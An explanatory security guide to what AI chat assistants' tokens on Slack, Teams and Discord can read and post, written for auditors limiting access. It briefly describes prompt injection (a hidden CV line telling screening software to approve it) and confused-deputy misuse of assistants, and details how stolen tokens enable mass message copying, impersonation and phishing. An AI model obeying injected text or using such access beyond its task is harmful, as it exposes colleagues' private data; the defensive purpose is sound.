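# AI assistants with too much access on workplace chat platforms: what their tokens expose and how to limit it

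## Tokens, scopes and bots on workplace chat platforms

Workplace chat platforms such as Slack, Microsoft Teams and Discord carry much of a company's daily conversation, in public channels that any employee can open and in private channels and direct messages. Many companies now connect these platforms to AI assistants, programs built around a large language model that answer questions in the chat, summarise discussions and post messages. The platform gives each assistant a token, a secret string sent with every request, instead of a name and password. The token's permissions determine what the assistant can read and where it can write, as well as what a thief could do with the token. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens from Drift, an AI chat product of the sales-software company Salesloft, and used them to copy data out of hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts.

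Slack documents its token system in the most detail and makes the best example. Teams and Discord use other names and somewhat different rules.

### An assistant's ordinary day

In the worked example in Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, an employee asks the assistant where yesterday's discussion with Jason about reporting left off. The assistant searches the workspace for people named Jason, finds two, and asks which one the employee means. It then searches yesterday's messages, finds a likely match in a data-analytics channel, fetches the whole thread and sends the text to the language model, which writes a summary. When the employee wants quarterly figures added to the thread, the assistant posts them there.

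This takes four requests to Slack's servers: two searches, a fetch of the thread, and a post. Each request carries a token. Slack does not require a search before a fetch, so anyone who has the token and knows a channel's identifier can request its messages directly.

The language model usually doesn't receive the token, because the software around it attaches the token to each request. An attacker can abuse the assistant either by stealing the token and using it elsewhere, or by manipulating the model into making the requests.

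Someone who steals a Slack token needs nothing else to use it, because Slack's tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in every way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A copy from a log file or a developer's laptop therefore works from another computer with no password prompt. According to Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow*, these tokens do not expire by default, so a stolen copy works until someone revokes it. Developers can turn on token rotation, which replaces tokens on a schedule, and can limit an app to a list of trusted network addresses, but they have to set up both themselves.

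### How an app gets its token

A Slack app starts with no access and gains it through scopes, which Slack's *Scopes* defines as the permissions an app requests in order to act. Each scope covers one kind of data or action. For example, `chat:write` lets an app post messages, and `channels:history` lets it read messages in public channels. An app with only `chat:write` cannot read messages.

Slack grants scopes through OAuth, an open standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. During installation, the app sends the person to a Slack page listing the scopes the app's developer has chosen. Once the person approves them, Slack sends the browser back to the app's own address with a temporary code that expires after ten minutes. The app's server then sends Slack the code and the app's client secret, which serves as the app's password, and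 receives the token.

Slack includes the third step so that the app must prove it has both the right code and the secret. Someone who only sees the code in a browser's address bar can't get a token. However, the token from this exchange works without the secret.

A single Slack install link can request one set of scopes for the app itself and another for acting as the person who installs it. Slack then returns two tokens in one reply, which can give very different levels of access. Scopes also accumulate when an app is reinstalled. If a company installs an app that requests `channels:history` and later reinstalls it with a request for `channels:read`, the token ends up with both. The only way to remove a scope from a token is to revoke the token, so an assistant may still hold permissions from a forgotten pilot project.

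By default, any member of a Slack workspace can install an app without asking a Workspace Owner, according to Slack's *Manage app approval for your workspace*, although owners can limit members to approved apps. An owner who approves a request also approves the app's scopes, and if the company built the app itself, developers can later add new workflows under the same scopes. Restricting an app does not remove it from a workspace that already has it, so someone has to uninstall it.

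The installation screen lists every permission the app requests. If the developer has marked some scopes as optional, owners can choose which of them to allow, according to Slack's *Manage app requests for your workspace*. Slack's *Understand app permissions* warns that an app requesting the single scope named `bot` is an older app, which may have access to a wide range of information and actions. Newer apps must request each permission separately.

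### Bot, user and app-level tokens

Slack tokens start with a prefix that identifies their type, so an auditor who finds one in a configuration file can tell what kind it is.

| Type | Prefix | Whom it represents | Whose name appears on its posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot token | `xoxb-` | The app, through its own bot user | The app's |
| User token | `xoxp-` | The person who authorised the app | That person's |
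| App-level token | `xapp-` | The app across every organisation that has installed it | None, as it serves app-wide functions |

A bot token belongs to the app, not to an employee. Slack's *Tokens* recommends bot tokens for most purposes, partly because the app keeps running after the person who installed it leaves the company. A user token lets the app act as a particular person. Ussery (2026) writes in *Bot and user tokens explained*, a post on Slack's developer blog, that the app can then see the channels that person can see. Ussery advises developers to request user tokens only when a feature has to appear under a person's name or needs something only that person can reach.

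Slack's app-level tokens work only with a few functions that concern the app as a whole, such as opening the live connection, called Socket Mode, over which an app receives events. Slack's *conversations.history method*, the reference page for reading a channel, is inconsistent about these tokens. Its table of tokens and the conversations they can reach includes a row for app-level tokens, but its scope list includes only bot and user tokens. The row is probably left over from an older kind of app. Even if it is, an `xapp-` token is still sensitive because the events sent over the live connection include new messages.

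Slack's other token types include short-lived workflow tokens (`xwfp-`), each for a single run of an automated workflow, and configuration tokens, which developers use to create apps.

### The two checks on every request

A token can read messages in a conversation only if it has the right scope and the bot or person behind it has access to that conversation. The scope determines which kind of conversation the token may read: `channels:history` covers public channels, `groups:history` private channels, `im:history` direct messages and `mpim:history` group direct messages. No scope is specific to an individual channel, so that level of access depends on membership.

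Suppose a Slack assistant has a bot token with the scopes `channels:history` and `groups:history`, and staff have added the bot to the public channel #support and to a private channel for engineers. It can read both. It cannot read the finance team's private channel, despite having the scope for private channels, because it is not a member. It cannot read anyone's direct messages because it lacks the scope, and Slack returns the error `missing_scope` if it tries. It also cannot fetch the history of the public channel #announcements, even though every employee can open that channel. Slack returns `not_in_channel`, with the explanation that only user tokens can read public channels they are not in.

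With a user token, the same two scopes let an app read every public channel in the workspace and every private channel the token's owner belongs to, without anyone inviting the app. A list of scopes is therefore little guide to an app's access unless the token type is also known.

A bot token can also gain access to more messages without any change to its scopes. Each time a colleague adds the bot to another private channel, a token with `groups:history` can read that channel too.

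Slack's `search:read.public` scope covers the workspace's public channels whether or not the bot has joined them, so an auditor who checks only the bot's channel memberships will underestimate what it can search. A search with a bot token must include an action token, a string that Slack sends to the app when somebody mentions it or messages it. User tokens don't need an action token, and only they can search private channels and direct messages.

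### Three things people mean by "admin-level"

Security reviews often record that an assistant has "admin-level access" to Slack. The phrase can describe three situations with very different consequences.

The most common case is a bot that an administrator installed. Its token carries only the scopes shown on the approval screen, not the administrator's own rights. With the same scopes and channels, the app can read exactly as much whether a Workspace Owner or a new recruit installed it. The belief that bots inherit their installer's rights is widespread and has some basis in Slack's early custom integrations, whose tokens had the full powers of the user who created them. Slack no longer recommends these tokens, but an old script may still depend on one.

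On the support forum of n8n, a tool for automating office workflows, JOOL asked in *Slack Integration in n8n* whether a Workspace Owner's authorisation would give every employee who builds workflows in n8n access to sensitive Slack content. The reply was that the app gets only the scopes the owner grants, and that the danger is in granting broad scopes that anyone using the integration can then exploit. This is right for a bot token but incomplete for a user token, because a user token's scopes apply to everything the owner can see.

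Serval, which sells IT-automation software, states in its documentation that its Slack administration connection mainly uses the authorising administrator's own user token, with the bot token kept for a few tasks that require it. The connection can do only what that person's role allows. Slack's table of permissions by role lists several powers that owners and administrators have and members lack, including deleting other people's messages, deactivating accounts and exporting data from public channels. The token's scopes still limit which of these an app can use. With `groups:history`, an owner's token can read only the private channels the owner belongs to, but owners tend to belong to the sensitive ones. Ussery gives admin-only channels as an example of what a user token can reach.

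Last, some tokens carry scopes made for administration. Large companies on Slack's Enterprise plans join many workspaces into one organisation, and scopes whose names begin with `admin.` work across all of it. Slack's *admin.chat:read scope*, for example, lets an app read messages in conversations through a separate set of administrative requests. An app can get such a scope only if an Owner or Admin of the organisation installs the app on the whole organisation. An older scope, `admin`, gives access to the workspace's access logs and to the interface companies use to manage accounts in bulk, provided the installer is an administrator entitled to grant it.

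An auditor can usually tell the three apart in a minute. A token with an `xoxb-` prefix and no administration scopes belongs to an ordinary bot, whoever installed it. A token with an `xoxp-` prefix belongs to a user, and the auditor needs to find out which one. Slack also returns the token's current scopes in a header with every response, and any entry beginning with `admin` means the token has administration scopes.

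### Terms for what goes wrong

Security teams use the phrase "blast radius" for everything an attacker can read, change or impersonate after compromising one credential or system. The term has no standard definition. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates the idea with an invented scenario. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and can then use the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments.

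The principle of least privilege limits this damage in advance. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as restricting access to the minimum a user or program needs for its assigned tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate's example of a violation of the principle is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

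Prompt injection means planting text in something an assistant will read, so that the model follows the text as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve the CV. On a chat platform, the planted text could be in a message or a shared file.

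A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing records. A user told it to write some optional output to the billing file, and it overwrote the records. An assistant that belongs to a private channel is in much the same position when a colleague from outside the channel asks what people said there. Hardy could repair the compiler by separating the user's authority from the compiler's own. David C doubts that anyone can do the same inside a language model, which has no firm boundary between instructions and data. David C advises designers to limit what the model can do with controls outside it.

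## Working out what an assistant's token can read

An auditor can work out what a Slack token reads in five steps:

1. Identify the token's type and, for a user token, the person it represents.
2. List the scopes the token holds.
3. List the conversations the bot or person belongs to.
4. Add the conversations the app can join by itself, and note who could add it to others.
5. Add files and search, which follow rules of their own.

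The type comes first because a bot token and a user token with identical scopes can differ by hundreds of channels.

### Token type and scopes

A token's prefix shows its type, and Slack's `auth.test` request returns the account behind it. Among the less common types, a service token, which developers create for Slack's command-line tools, is a user token that never expires and can't be rotated, according to Slack. A workflow token lasts 15 minutes at most, but it can sometimes read a private channel that its bot has never joined. Slack calls this "borrowed visibility", and it requires that the person who started the workflow belongs to the channel and either started the workflow there or picked the channel in the workflow's form. These channels won't appear in a list of the bot's memberships.

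The `x-oauth-scopes` response header is the most reliable record of a Slack token's current scopes. A second header, `x-accepted-oauth-scopes`, lists the scopes that Slack checks for on that request, as Slack's *Legacy OAuth scopes* explains. The app's configuration page is less reliable because it may include optional scopes that the installer declined and may omit scopes left over from an earlier installation.

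An app's list of scopes can also grow after a company has approved it. In February 2025 PagerDuty, whose software alerts engineers to outages, added `channels:history` and `groups:history` as optional scopes so that customers could use its AI features from Slack. According to PagerDuty's *Slack Permission Changelog*, workspaces that had already connected kept their old scopes unless they opted in. PagerDuty requests the new scopes from any workspace that connects later, unless the customer contacts support. Opting out requires revoking the token, which also disconnects the app from private channels.

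| Scope | What it opens | With a bot token | With a user token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `channels:history` | Messages in public channels | Channels the bot is in | Every public channel |
| `groups:history` | Messages in private channels | Channels the bot is in | Channels the person is in |
| `im:history` | Direct messages | Conversations with the bot | All of the person's own |
| `mpim:history` | Group direct messages | Groups that include the bot | Groups that include the person |
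| `channels:read` | Names and basic details of public channels, no messages | Every public channel | Every public channel |
| `channels:join` | Joining public channels without an invitation | Any public channel still in use | Not available; `channels:write` does this |
| `files:read` | File details and downloads | Files in conversations the bot is in | Files the person can see |
| `search:read.public` | Search of public channels | Every public channel, once someone contacts the assistant | Every public channel |
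| `search:read.private`, `search:read.im`, `search:read.mpim` | Search of private channels, direct messages and group direct messages | Not available | The person's own |
| `search:read.files` | Search for files, without downloads | Public files | Files in the kinds of conversation the other search scopes cover |
| `search:read` (older) | Search of the workspace | Not available | Whatever the person can search |
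| `admin.conversations:read`, `admin.conversations:write` | Finding and managing channels across an organisation | Not available | Private channels too, if the installer's role allows |
| `discovery:read` | Messages and files across an organisation | Not available | Everything, with Slack's approval |

Slack's short descriptions of the history scopes understate what a user token can read. *channels:history scope* describes access to public channels "that your Slack app has been added to" and lists both bot and user tokens as supported. That limit applies only to bot tokens, since a user token covers every public channel.

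The difference is just as large for direct messages. With the `im:history` scope, a bot token can read only people's conversations with the bot, while a user token can read all of its owner's direct messages, including those from colleagues who never approved the app.

Old tokens may carry scopes that Slack has since deprecated. The `read` scope lets an app inspect a wide range of data, and `client` lets it receive all workspace events as they happen. An auditor who finds either should assume the token can read everything its owner can see until someone shows otherwise.

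### Channels the app belongs to, and channels it can join

Slack's `users.conversations` request returns the conversations that the bot or person belongs to. Each kind of conversation needs its own listing scope. Informatica's *Scopes in Slack*, written for a data-integration product, lists these scopes as `channels:read`, `groups:read`, `im:read` and `mpim:read`. A token with `groups:history` but not `groups:read` can therefore read private channels that it cannot list. An auditor who gets back no private channels should check that the token has `groups:read` before concluding that there are none.

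A bot added to a channel can read messages posted before it joined, except those the company's retention settings have deleted. A request for the channel's messages that gives no start or end date covers the entire history, in batches of up to 999. Replies inside threads need a separate request, but the same scopes cover it.

A bot with the `channels:join` scope can add itself to public channels. Cisco's *Slack*, the documentation for a security-automation connector, gives this as the scope for joining a conversation. The bot sends one request to join a channel and another to read it. Slack's *conversations.join method* lists errors for archived channels and for types of conversation that an app cannot join this way. If a token has both `channels:join` and `channels:history`, an auditor should count every active public channel as readable, including those the bot has not joined.

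In a private channel, by contrast, an existing member has to add each newcomer, whether a person or a bot. An app can send invitations itself, but Slack's *conversations.invite method* requires the caller to be in the channel already and doesn't let callers invite themselves. Slack's `groups:write` scope lets an app manage only the private channels it has been part of or has created. So no ordinary scope gets a bot into a private channel from outside. Its access depends on the judgement of several hundred colleagues, any of whom may add it to a channel for convenience.

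Bots can also gain access to a channel without an invitation by creating it. In 2026 Slack introduced Slack Code, which lets an assistant open a new channel from an existing conversation and carry the context over. Slack also began telling assistants what a user has open, such as a channel, direct message or document, when the user writes to them. This can reveal that a private conversation exists, though the assistant still needs the usual access to read the messages.

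### Files and search

According to Slack's *files:read scope*, an app with that scope can see information about files and download them. Slack's *files.list method* describes how a program can filter files by channel, uploader, date or type (such as PDF, Google document or zip archive) in a single request. Each entry in the reply includes a private download link. An assistant given this scope to summarise one attached report can also download every other attachment in its conversations.

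A search of public channels includes those that the person asking has not joined, according to Slack's *search:read.public scope*. Searching private channels and direct messages requires consent from both an administrator and the user, and the user can later withdraw theirs. Slack says the results also depend on where someone asks. A question in a public channel returns results only from public channels. In a private channel or group direct message, the search covers that conversation and the workspace's public channels. In a channel shared with another company, it covers only that channel.

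These limits keep an assistant from repeating private material in front of the wrong people, but they are unlikely to stop someone who has stolen a user token. Searches with a user token need no action token, so Slack may have no channel to apply the limits to. Slack's sample request for such a search covers public and private channels, direct messages and group direct messages. Slack also forbids apps from storing search results or scraping a workspace, but these rules for developers would not stop a thief.

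A token with both `search:read.files` and `search:read.public` can find public files, and adding `search:read.private` extends the search to private ones. Downloading the files still requires `files:read`.

Slack's legacy search request accepts only user tokens and returns up to 10,000 results per query (100 pages of 100). An auditor who finds its broad `search:read` scope on a token should count everything the user can search as readable with that token.

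### Private channels the administrator is not in

A token with administration scopes can reach private channels that the administrator who installed the app has never joined, if that administrator's channel-management role includes private channels. By default, only the Primary Owner can manage private channels across the whole organisation, but according to Slack's *Manage permissions for channel management tools*, the Primary Owner can extend this permission to other owners and admins.

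An app that meets this condition can search the organisation for private channels and then read their contents in one of two ways. The first is to add someone to the channel. Slack's `admin.conversations.invite` method covers private channels. Unlike the documentation for the ordinary invite method, its documentation lists no requirement that the caller already be a member and no rule against callers adding themselves. Once the administrator's own account is in the channel, a token for that account with `groups:history` can read the channel from the beginning.

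The app can also make the channel public with the request described in Slack's *admin.conversations.convertToPublic method*, and any member of the workspace can then open it. According to Slack's *Convert a channel to private or public*, the files in the channel stay public even if someone makes the channel private again.

Either route is visible when an owner or admin uses it from Slack's management dashboard, because Slack posts a message in the channel naming the person and the action, according to Slack's *Use channel management tools*. Slack doesn't mention this notice for the equivalent requests from an app, so a company should test whether they trigger it before relying on it. The dashboard doesn't display private messages, which may be why some administrators believe their role gives them no access to those messages.

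The invitation route does not work for direct messages or group direct messages. Three other kinds of administrative access need checking separately:

- The `admin.chat:read` scope. Slack doesn't limit it to conversations the administrator belongs to, so an auditor should assume that it goes further.
- The Admin Oversight API, which covers private channels, direct messages and group direct messages. An organisation owner has to ask Slack to enable it, and Slack's *Using the Admin Oversight API* gives a limit of 100 messages an hour.
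- The Discovery API, with which organisation owners can export messages and files from any workspace, back to the day it was created. Slack allows it only for security and compliance uses, through approved apps.

A chat assistant has no ordinary reason to hold any of these. But some organisation-wide scopes expose less than they appear to. For example, `auditlogs:read` gives access to a record of security events across the organisation but, according to Salesforce's *Use Discovery and Audit Logs APIs*, not to message or file content.

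### A worked count

This example uses an invented company with 400 staff on one Slack workspace under an Enterprise plan. The workspace has 900 public channels and 300 private ones, all active, and staff have 6,000 direct and group direct conversations among themselves. Every token in the table has `channels:history` and `groups:history`, and none has search scopes. The manager belongs to 45 private channels and the organisation owner to 30.

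| Token | Working | Channels | Share of all 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot in 12 public channels | 12 | 12 | 1% |
| The same bot with `channels:join` | 900 public | 900 | 75% |
| The same bot after invitations to 40 private channels | 900 + 40 | 940 | 78% |
| Manager's user token | 900 + 45 | 945 | 79% |
| Organisation owner's user token with administration scopes | 900 + 30 + 270 | 1,200 | 100% |

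The owner's token can read 930 channels immediately. The other 270 are private channels the owner isn't in, so the app has to add the owner to them or convert them before the token can read them.

Direct messages add to what the people's tokens can read. Suppose the manager has 110 direct conversations and 25 group ones, and the manager's token also has `im:history` and `mpim:history`. The token can then read 945 + 110 + 25 = 1,080 conversations. An app with Discovery access would reach all 1,200 channels and all 6,000 direct and group conversations, for a total of 7,200.

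The largest jump in the table comes from the `channels:join` scope, which takes the bot from 12 channels to 900. Giving the original bot `search:read.public` instead would let the assistant find about as much, since it could search all 900 public channels whenever somebody asked it a question. The 40 private channels add only about 4% to the bot's total, but companies usually make a channel private because its contents are sensitive. An auditor should therefore list private channels by name, not just count them.

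The count also doesn't show how fast messages can be copied, which determines how much a thief can take before anyone notices. For apps from Slack's Marketplace and internal apps, including assistants a company builds for itself, Slack allows at least 50 history requests a minute and recommends no more than 200 messages in each. If the invented company's channels held two million messages, an app could copy them in 200 minutes, or in about 40 minutes with the maximum batch of 999. Copying thread replies would take additional time. Since May 2025, Slack has limited new commercial apps from outside the Marketplace to one request a minute and 15 messages a request, so copying the same messages would take about 93 days.

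### Passwords, keys and documents behind the chat

People paste passwords and API keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in to one another, into chat messages. Anyone who can read those messages can try the passwords and keys, so a token's reach includes any system they unlock.

Heino Gevers of Mimecast, which sells security software for email and chat, described to IT-Online how AI assistants spread exposed keys. An employee in a hurry pastes a key into a shared workspace. Later another department's assistant, connected to the same Slack channel, indexes the channel, and the key ends up in that team's tool history too, even though every permission worked as intended. Gevers says one such key can open customer records, source code or the payroll system.

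The mechanism is plausible because it follows from how channel access works, but Gevers gives no figure for how often it happens. Mimecast sells a product in this area. The article's headline number measures worry, with more than 70% of IT security decision makers expecting attacks on platforms such as Slack, Teams and Zoom to harm their business in 2026.

Security vendors sell scanners that look for secrets in chat, but these also need wide access. SailPoint's *Slack permissions reference* lists permissions to monitor new messages in public and private channels and to scan uploaded files, plus `discovery:read` for large organisations. The scanner's token belongs in the same audit as the assistant's and may well be able to read more.

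An auditor can do a rough check for exposed keys without a new product. Many keys begin with a fixed prefix, as Slack's own tokens do, so the auditor can search for common prefixes in the channels the assistant can read. The auditor should count any system that a working key opens as within the assistant's reach. If a message in a deployment channel contains the password to the customer database, someone who steals the assistant's token can also get into the database, unless another control, such as a network restriction, blocks access.

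The owner of a key posted in a message has to replace it, even if the message has been deleted. Another tool may already have a copy, and if an Enterprise customer keeps edits and deletions, Slack's Admin Oversight API returns the original text of a deleted message.

Documents need a similar check. Slack stores uploaded PDFs, and `files:read` is enough to download them. A Google document shared in a channel also appears in Slack's file list, but it stays in Google Drive under Google's permissions, and the Slack token yields its title and link. If the document's owner has opened it to anyone with the link, the link is enough to read it. Slack's own files can also have public links, and `public_url_shared` in each file's record shows which ones do. If the assistant also connects to Google Drive directly, it does so with a separate credential, which needs its own count.

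### Microsoft Teams

Apps read Teams through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365, which has two types of permission. With delegated permissions, an app acts for a signed-in person and can read only what that person can. With application permissions, which an administrator has to approve, the app acts by itself. Most application permissions cover the company's whole tenant, meaning everything in its Microsoft 365 account.

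The application permission `ChannelMessage.Read.All` lets an app read messages in every channel of every team, including private channels, without being added to any of them. `Chat.Read.All` does the same for one-to-one and group chats. If the invented company used Teams, an assistant with both permissions could read all 7,200 conversations as soon as an administrator approved it. The same access on Slack requires the Discovery API and Slack's agreement.

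`ChannelMessage.Read.All` is the name of both an application permission and a delegated permission, and the delegated one gives access only to channels that the signed-in person can read. An auditor therefore has to check the permission's type as well as its name. A Graph token lists application permissions in the `roles` field and delegated permissions in the `scp` field.

Reading files requires separate permissions. Teams stores channel files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document system, and chat files in the sender's OneDrive, so neither message permission covers them. The application permission `Files.Read.All` gives access to these and every other file in the company's SharePoint sites and OneDrive accounts, including sites unrelated to Teams. With it, an assistant that summarises attachments in one project channel could also read the personnel department's folders. Microsoft also offers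 permissions limited to single teams and sites.

Microsoft Graph tokens usually expire after about an hour. The app can request new ones with its client secret or certificate, which may last for months or years, so a count of what the assistant can read should cover any token that credential can obtain.

### Discord

Discord groups channels into servers and attaches permissions to roles. To read a channel's past messages, a bot needs the View Channel and Read Message History permissions. Discord combines the permissions of the role that everyone has with those of the bot's own roles, then applies any exceptions that the server's managers have set for the channel. Managers usually use these exceptions to make a channel private, denying View Channel to everyone and allowing it to a few roles.

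A bot with the Administrator permission bypasses the exceptions and can read every channel on the server, including those the managers have restricted. A bot without it still starts with more access than a Slack bot, because it can read all the channels open to ordinary members without joining them one at a time. With the invented company's channels, a bot could read 900 on arrival, or 1,200 with Administrator.

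No permission lets a Discord bot read direct messages between other people. Discord also leaves the text of most messages blank unless the bot's developer has turned on a setting called the Message Content intent. The exceptions include messages that mention the bot and direct messages to it. Attachments arrive as part of the message, so Discord has no equivalent of `files:read`.

A Discord bot has one token for all the servers it has joined, whereas Slack issues a separate bot token for each installation. If the Discord token for a vendor's assistant is stolen, the thief gains access to every customer's server. Customers cannot replace the token themselves and can only remove the bot from their own server or reduce its role there.

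## What someone holding the token can post and in whose name

Most workplace assistants can post messages as well as read them, so someone who steals an assistant's token can usually write to the company's staff. On Slack, the token's type and scopes determine whose name and picture appear on the message.

| What the thief holds | Name and picture colleagues see | What reveals an app |
|---|---|---|
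| Bot token with `chat:write` | The assistant's own | The usual "APP" label, which is also on the assistant's real messages |
| Bot token with `chat:write` and `chat:write.customize` | Any the thief chooses, including a colleague's | The "APP" label, and the app's profile when someone clicks the name |
| User token with `chat:write` | Those of the person the token represents | No label that Slack documents for readers, though other apps can detect it |

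### Posting as the assistant

Someone who steals a Slack bot token with the `chat:write` scope can post as the assistant. Colleagues see the assistant's usual name and picture, and a direct message appears below its earlier ones. Nothing on screen distinguishes the thief's message from a real one, because Slack receives the same kind of request with the same token in both cases.

Salesforce's *Permission Scopes* explains that a bot can post in a channel only if it is a member. Slack's *chat:write.public scope* describes an additional scope that lifts this limit for public channels.

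Direct messages are less restricted. According to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, a bot needs only a colleague's user ID to message them, and Slack opens the conversation if none exists. Slack generally lets an app post one message a second in a channel and several hundred a minute across the workspace. At the invented 400-person company, a thief with everyone's user ID could message all the staff in a minute or two.

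### Posting under a colleague's name

The `chat:write.customize` scope lets an app choose a name and picture for each message, including messages that share files. The app must also hold `chat:write` to use it, according to Slack's *chat:write.customize scope*. Slack intends the scope for messages an app sends on behalf of a person who has agreed. It tells developers to use the scope only after that person has taken some action, and to make clear beforehand that a message will follow, but someone with a stolen token can ignore both rules.

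In *Slack Attack*, Jennings (2023), of the security company Push Security, connected the automation service make.com to a Slack account and had its bot post under a colleague's name and photograph. The only visible difference from a normal message was a small "APP" label after the name. Clicking the name led to make.com's app, which Slack listed under the service's old name, Integromat, and not to the account that had connected it, so a colleague could not easily see who was responsible.

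An app can also pose as several people in one conversation. When an ordinary user changes their name and photo, Slack updates all their past messages to match, but each message from an app can show a different name and photo. In Jennings's example, an employee asks the chief financial officer to pay an invoice, the officer wants the chief executive's approval, and the bot posts that approval under the chief executive's name.

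According to Slack, when an app sends a customised message to a user ID, the message appears in that person's direct messages with Slack's own system account, so staff can't assume that everything in that conversation comes from Slack. The delete request doesn't work on messages an app sent while impersonating another user, which makes it harder for a thief to remove the evidence.

Some companies grant this scope because they are following a setup guide. Oracle's *Add Scopes to Your Slack App*, for example, lists both `chat:write.customize` and `chat:write.public` among the scopes to add. An assistant needs neither scope to post under its own name.

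### Posting as a real person

A thief with a user token that has `chat:write` can post as the person who authorised the app. Some integration tools add a footer to such messages, but a message without one may still have been sent through an app. In the support thread *Which Subscription Plan Allows Removing "Sent via Pipedream Connect" Branding*, a customer of the integration service Pipedream asks how to remove its footer, and the reply suggests a setting that turns it off.

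Unlike reading, posting with a user token works only in channels the person has joined. The token can also post in that person's direct messages, including one-to-one conversations with colleagues, which a bot normally can't enter. Someone holding a manager's token could continue the manager's existing conversation with a team member. Slack's posting restrictions depend on the person the token belongs to, so a Workspace Owner's token should also work in announcement channels where only owners may post.

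The manager might notice, since the messages appear in the manager's own Slack window. A thief could try to delete them first, because permission to send messages as a user also lets an app delete them.

AI assistants now commonly hold this kind of token. Slack runs a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI programs to other services, and products such as Claude, Perplexity and Cursor can connect to it. According to Slack, the server's tools work with a user token and can send or schedule messages in any type of conversation. Administrators can approve or refuse each product, and Slack's audit logs record what it does. Reading and searching don't require `chat:write`, so an assistant used only to look things up doesn't need it.

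Other assistants post from their own accounts. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, posts in channels as the Claude app, according to Anthropic's *Agent identity*. When it uses one employee's connection, such as a link to that person's account in another service, Anthropic says it records its actions there under the employee's name.

### Why colleagues believe the message

In Dark Reading's *Slack's Incoming Webhooks Can Be Weaponized in Phishing Attacks*, security researcher Graves points out that people discuss sensitive matters on Slack because they assume only employees can see them. Staff who assume this have little reason to question who sent a message that appears in the company's workspace from a known assistant.

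Staff also expect apps to send them links and requests. Slack tells members that an app may send them a direct message with, for example, a link to a survey. Assistants also ask for confirmation. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag shows an employee a prompt with three choices before it first uses that employee's own connections in a channel. Someone who answers such prompts every week may well answer a fake one.

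Email filters don't screen chat messages, which never pass through the mail system. Jennings writes that chat platforms lack the central security gateways that companies use for email, and that the pace of chat makes requests feel more urgent. A company that wants similar filtering for chat has to set it up separately.

### Phishing through apps and webhooks

Jennings automated phishing on Slack by having the make.com account watch public channels for messages containing the words "password" and "reset". When one appeared, the bot replied in the thread as "IT bot" with a link to a fake Google login page. Jennings expects this to work better than an unsolicited message because the employee has just asked for help.

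On make.com, watching the channels required a user token, which stops working when the company deactivates the person's account. The bot token that sent the replies keeps working, so a dismissed employee could go on posting through the bot until an administrator removes the app. Someone who steals an assistant's bot token may need only that token to read channels and post messages, if it has both `channels:history` and `chat:write.customize`.

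Incoming webhooks allow a similar attack without a token. An incoming webhook is a secret web address, and Slack posts as a message whatever a program sends to it. In LevelBlue's *Slack phishing attacks using webhooks*, Graves found 130,989 results for Slack webhook addresses in public code on GitHub, most of them showing the complete address. A webhook created for one channel could also post in others. In some cases it could post where only administrators were allowed to, apparently depending on who had created it.

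A webhook can't read anything, so Graves used one to get people to install an app that could read their files. The message told members of the general channel that their webhook settings needed updating and linked to an app called "Webhook Configuration". The link was a genuine slack.com address because it led to Slack's own approval page. If someone approved the app, it could list and download every file that person could open.

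Slack replied in April 2020 that webhooks are safe as long as they stay secret, and that it searches GitHub for exposed ones and disables them. Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks* states that a webhook belonging to a current Slack app cannot change its channel, name or picture. Older webhooks still can, according to Slack's *Legacy custom integrations incoming webhooks*, so an auditor should look for them as well as tokens.

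Graves and Jennings showed that the attacks work technically, but neither measured how many employees would fall for these messages.

### Messages that set off other software

Programs also read chat channels, and some act on what they read. In *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms* (USENIX Security 2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues tested whether one app could make another act by posting a message.

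Outsiders can't inspect the code of Slack and Teams apps, which run on their developers' own servers. The researchers therefore created private workspaces with no other members and installed a test app that had permission to act as a user. They then had it send messages to a few selected apps, with these results:

- The Teams app of Bitbucket, a service for storing code, merged code changes on command. When it asked for confirmation, the test app typed "yes".
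- The Teams app of Microsoft's Power Automate ran the user's automated workflows.
- MailClark's Slack app sent emails with the user named as the author.

After installation, none of these attacks needed the user to do anything or even be logged in. An emoji could serve as the trigger as well as a message. When the test app added an emoji to a message, Ziri, a Slack app for Twitter, reposted a tweet the researchers had chosen.

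To estimate how many apps were open to this, Chen and colleagues collected the permissions of 2,460 Slack apps in April 2021 and 1,304 Teams apps that November. On Slack, 563 apps (23%) requested a user scope for writing, which could let them trigger other apps. The 1,493 Slack apps (61%) with at least one reading scope might be triggered, but that is an upper limit, since an app can read messages without acting on them or ignore messages from other apps. On Teams, 427 apps (33%) accepted typed commands.

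The researchers also found a way around Slack's reading scopes. An app without permission to read private channels could post a link to a private message into the user's notes-to-self conversation. Slack then added a preview of the message, which the app could read with `im:history`. Of the 1,640 Slack apps that did not request the private-channel scope, only 11 had the permissions needed for this or a similar method. A new app could also take over another app's slash command, a shortcut such as `/zoom` that people type to call an app.

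Slack and Microsoft confirmed that the attacks worked but did not class them as security vulnerabilities. They regarded the workspace as a trusted environment and assumed that an attacker would first have to trick someone and that administrators would manage installations properly. These arguments are weaker when the attacker steals the token of an assistant the company has already approved.

The study's figures are about five years old, and the platforms have since changed parts of the design. In 2022 users had to accept all of an app's permissions or none, but Slack developers can now mark some as optional. Only an admin or owner can install Slack apps that request certain scopes, though members can still install other apps by default. Microsoft offers permissions limited to a single team or chat. However, *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) found both a description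 and a list of permissions for only 1,069 of more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 apps. Many of the apps requested broad access to the whole company's data.

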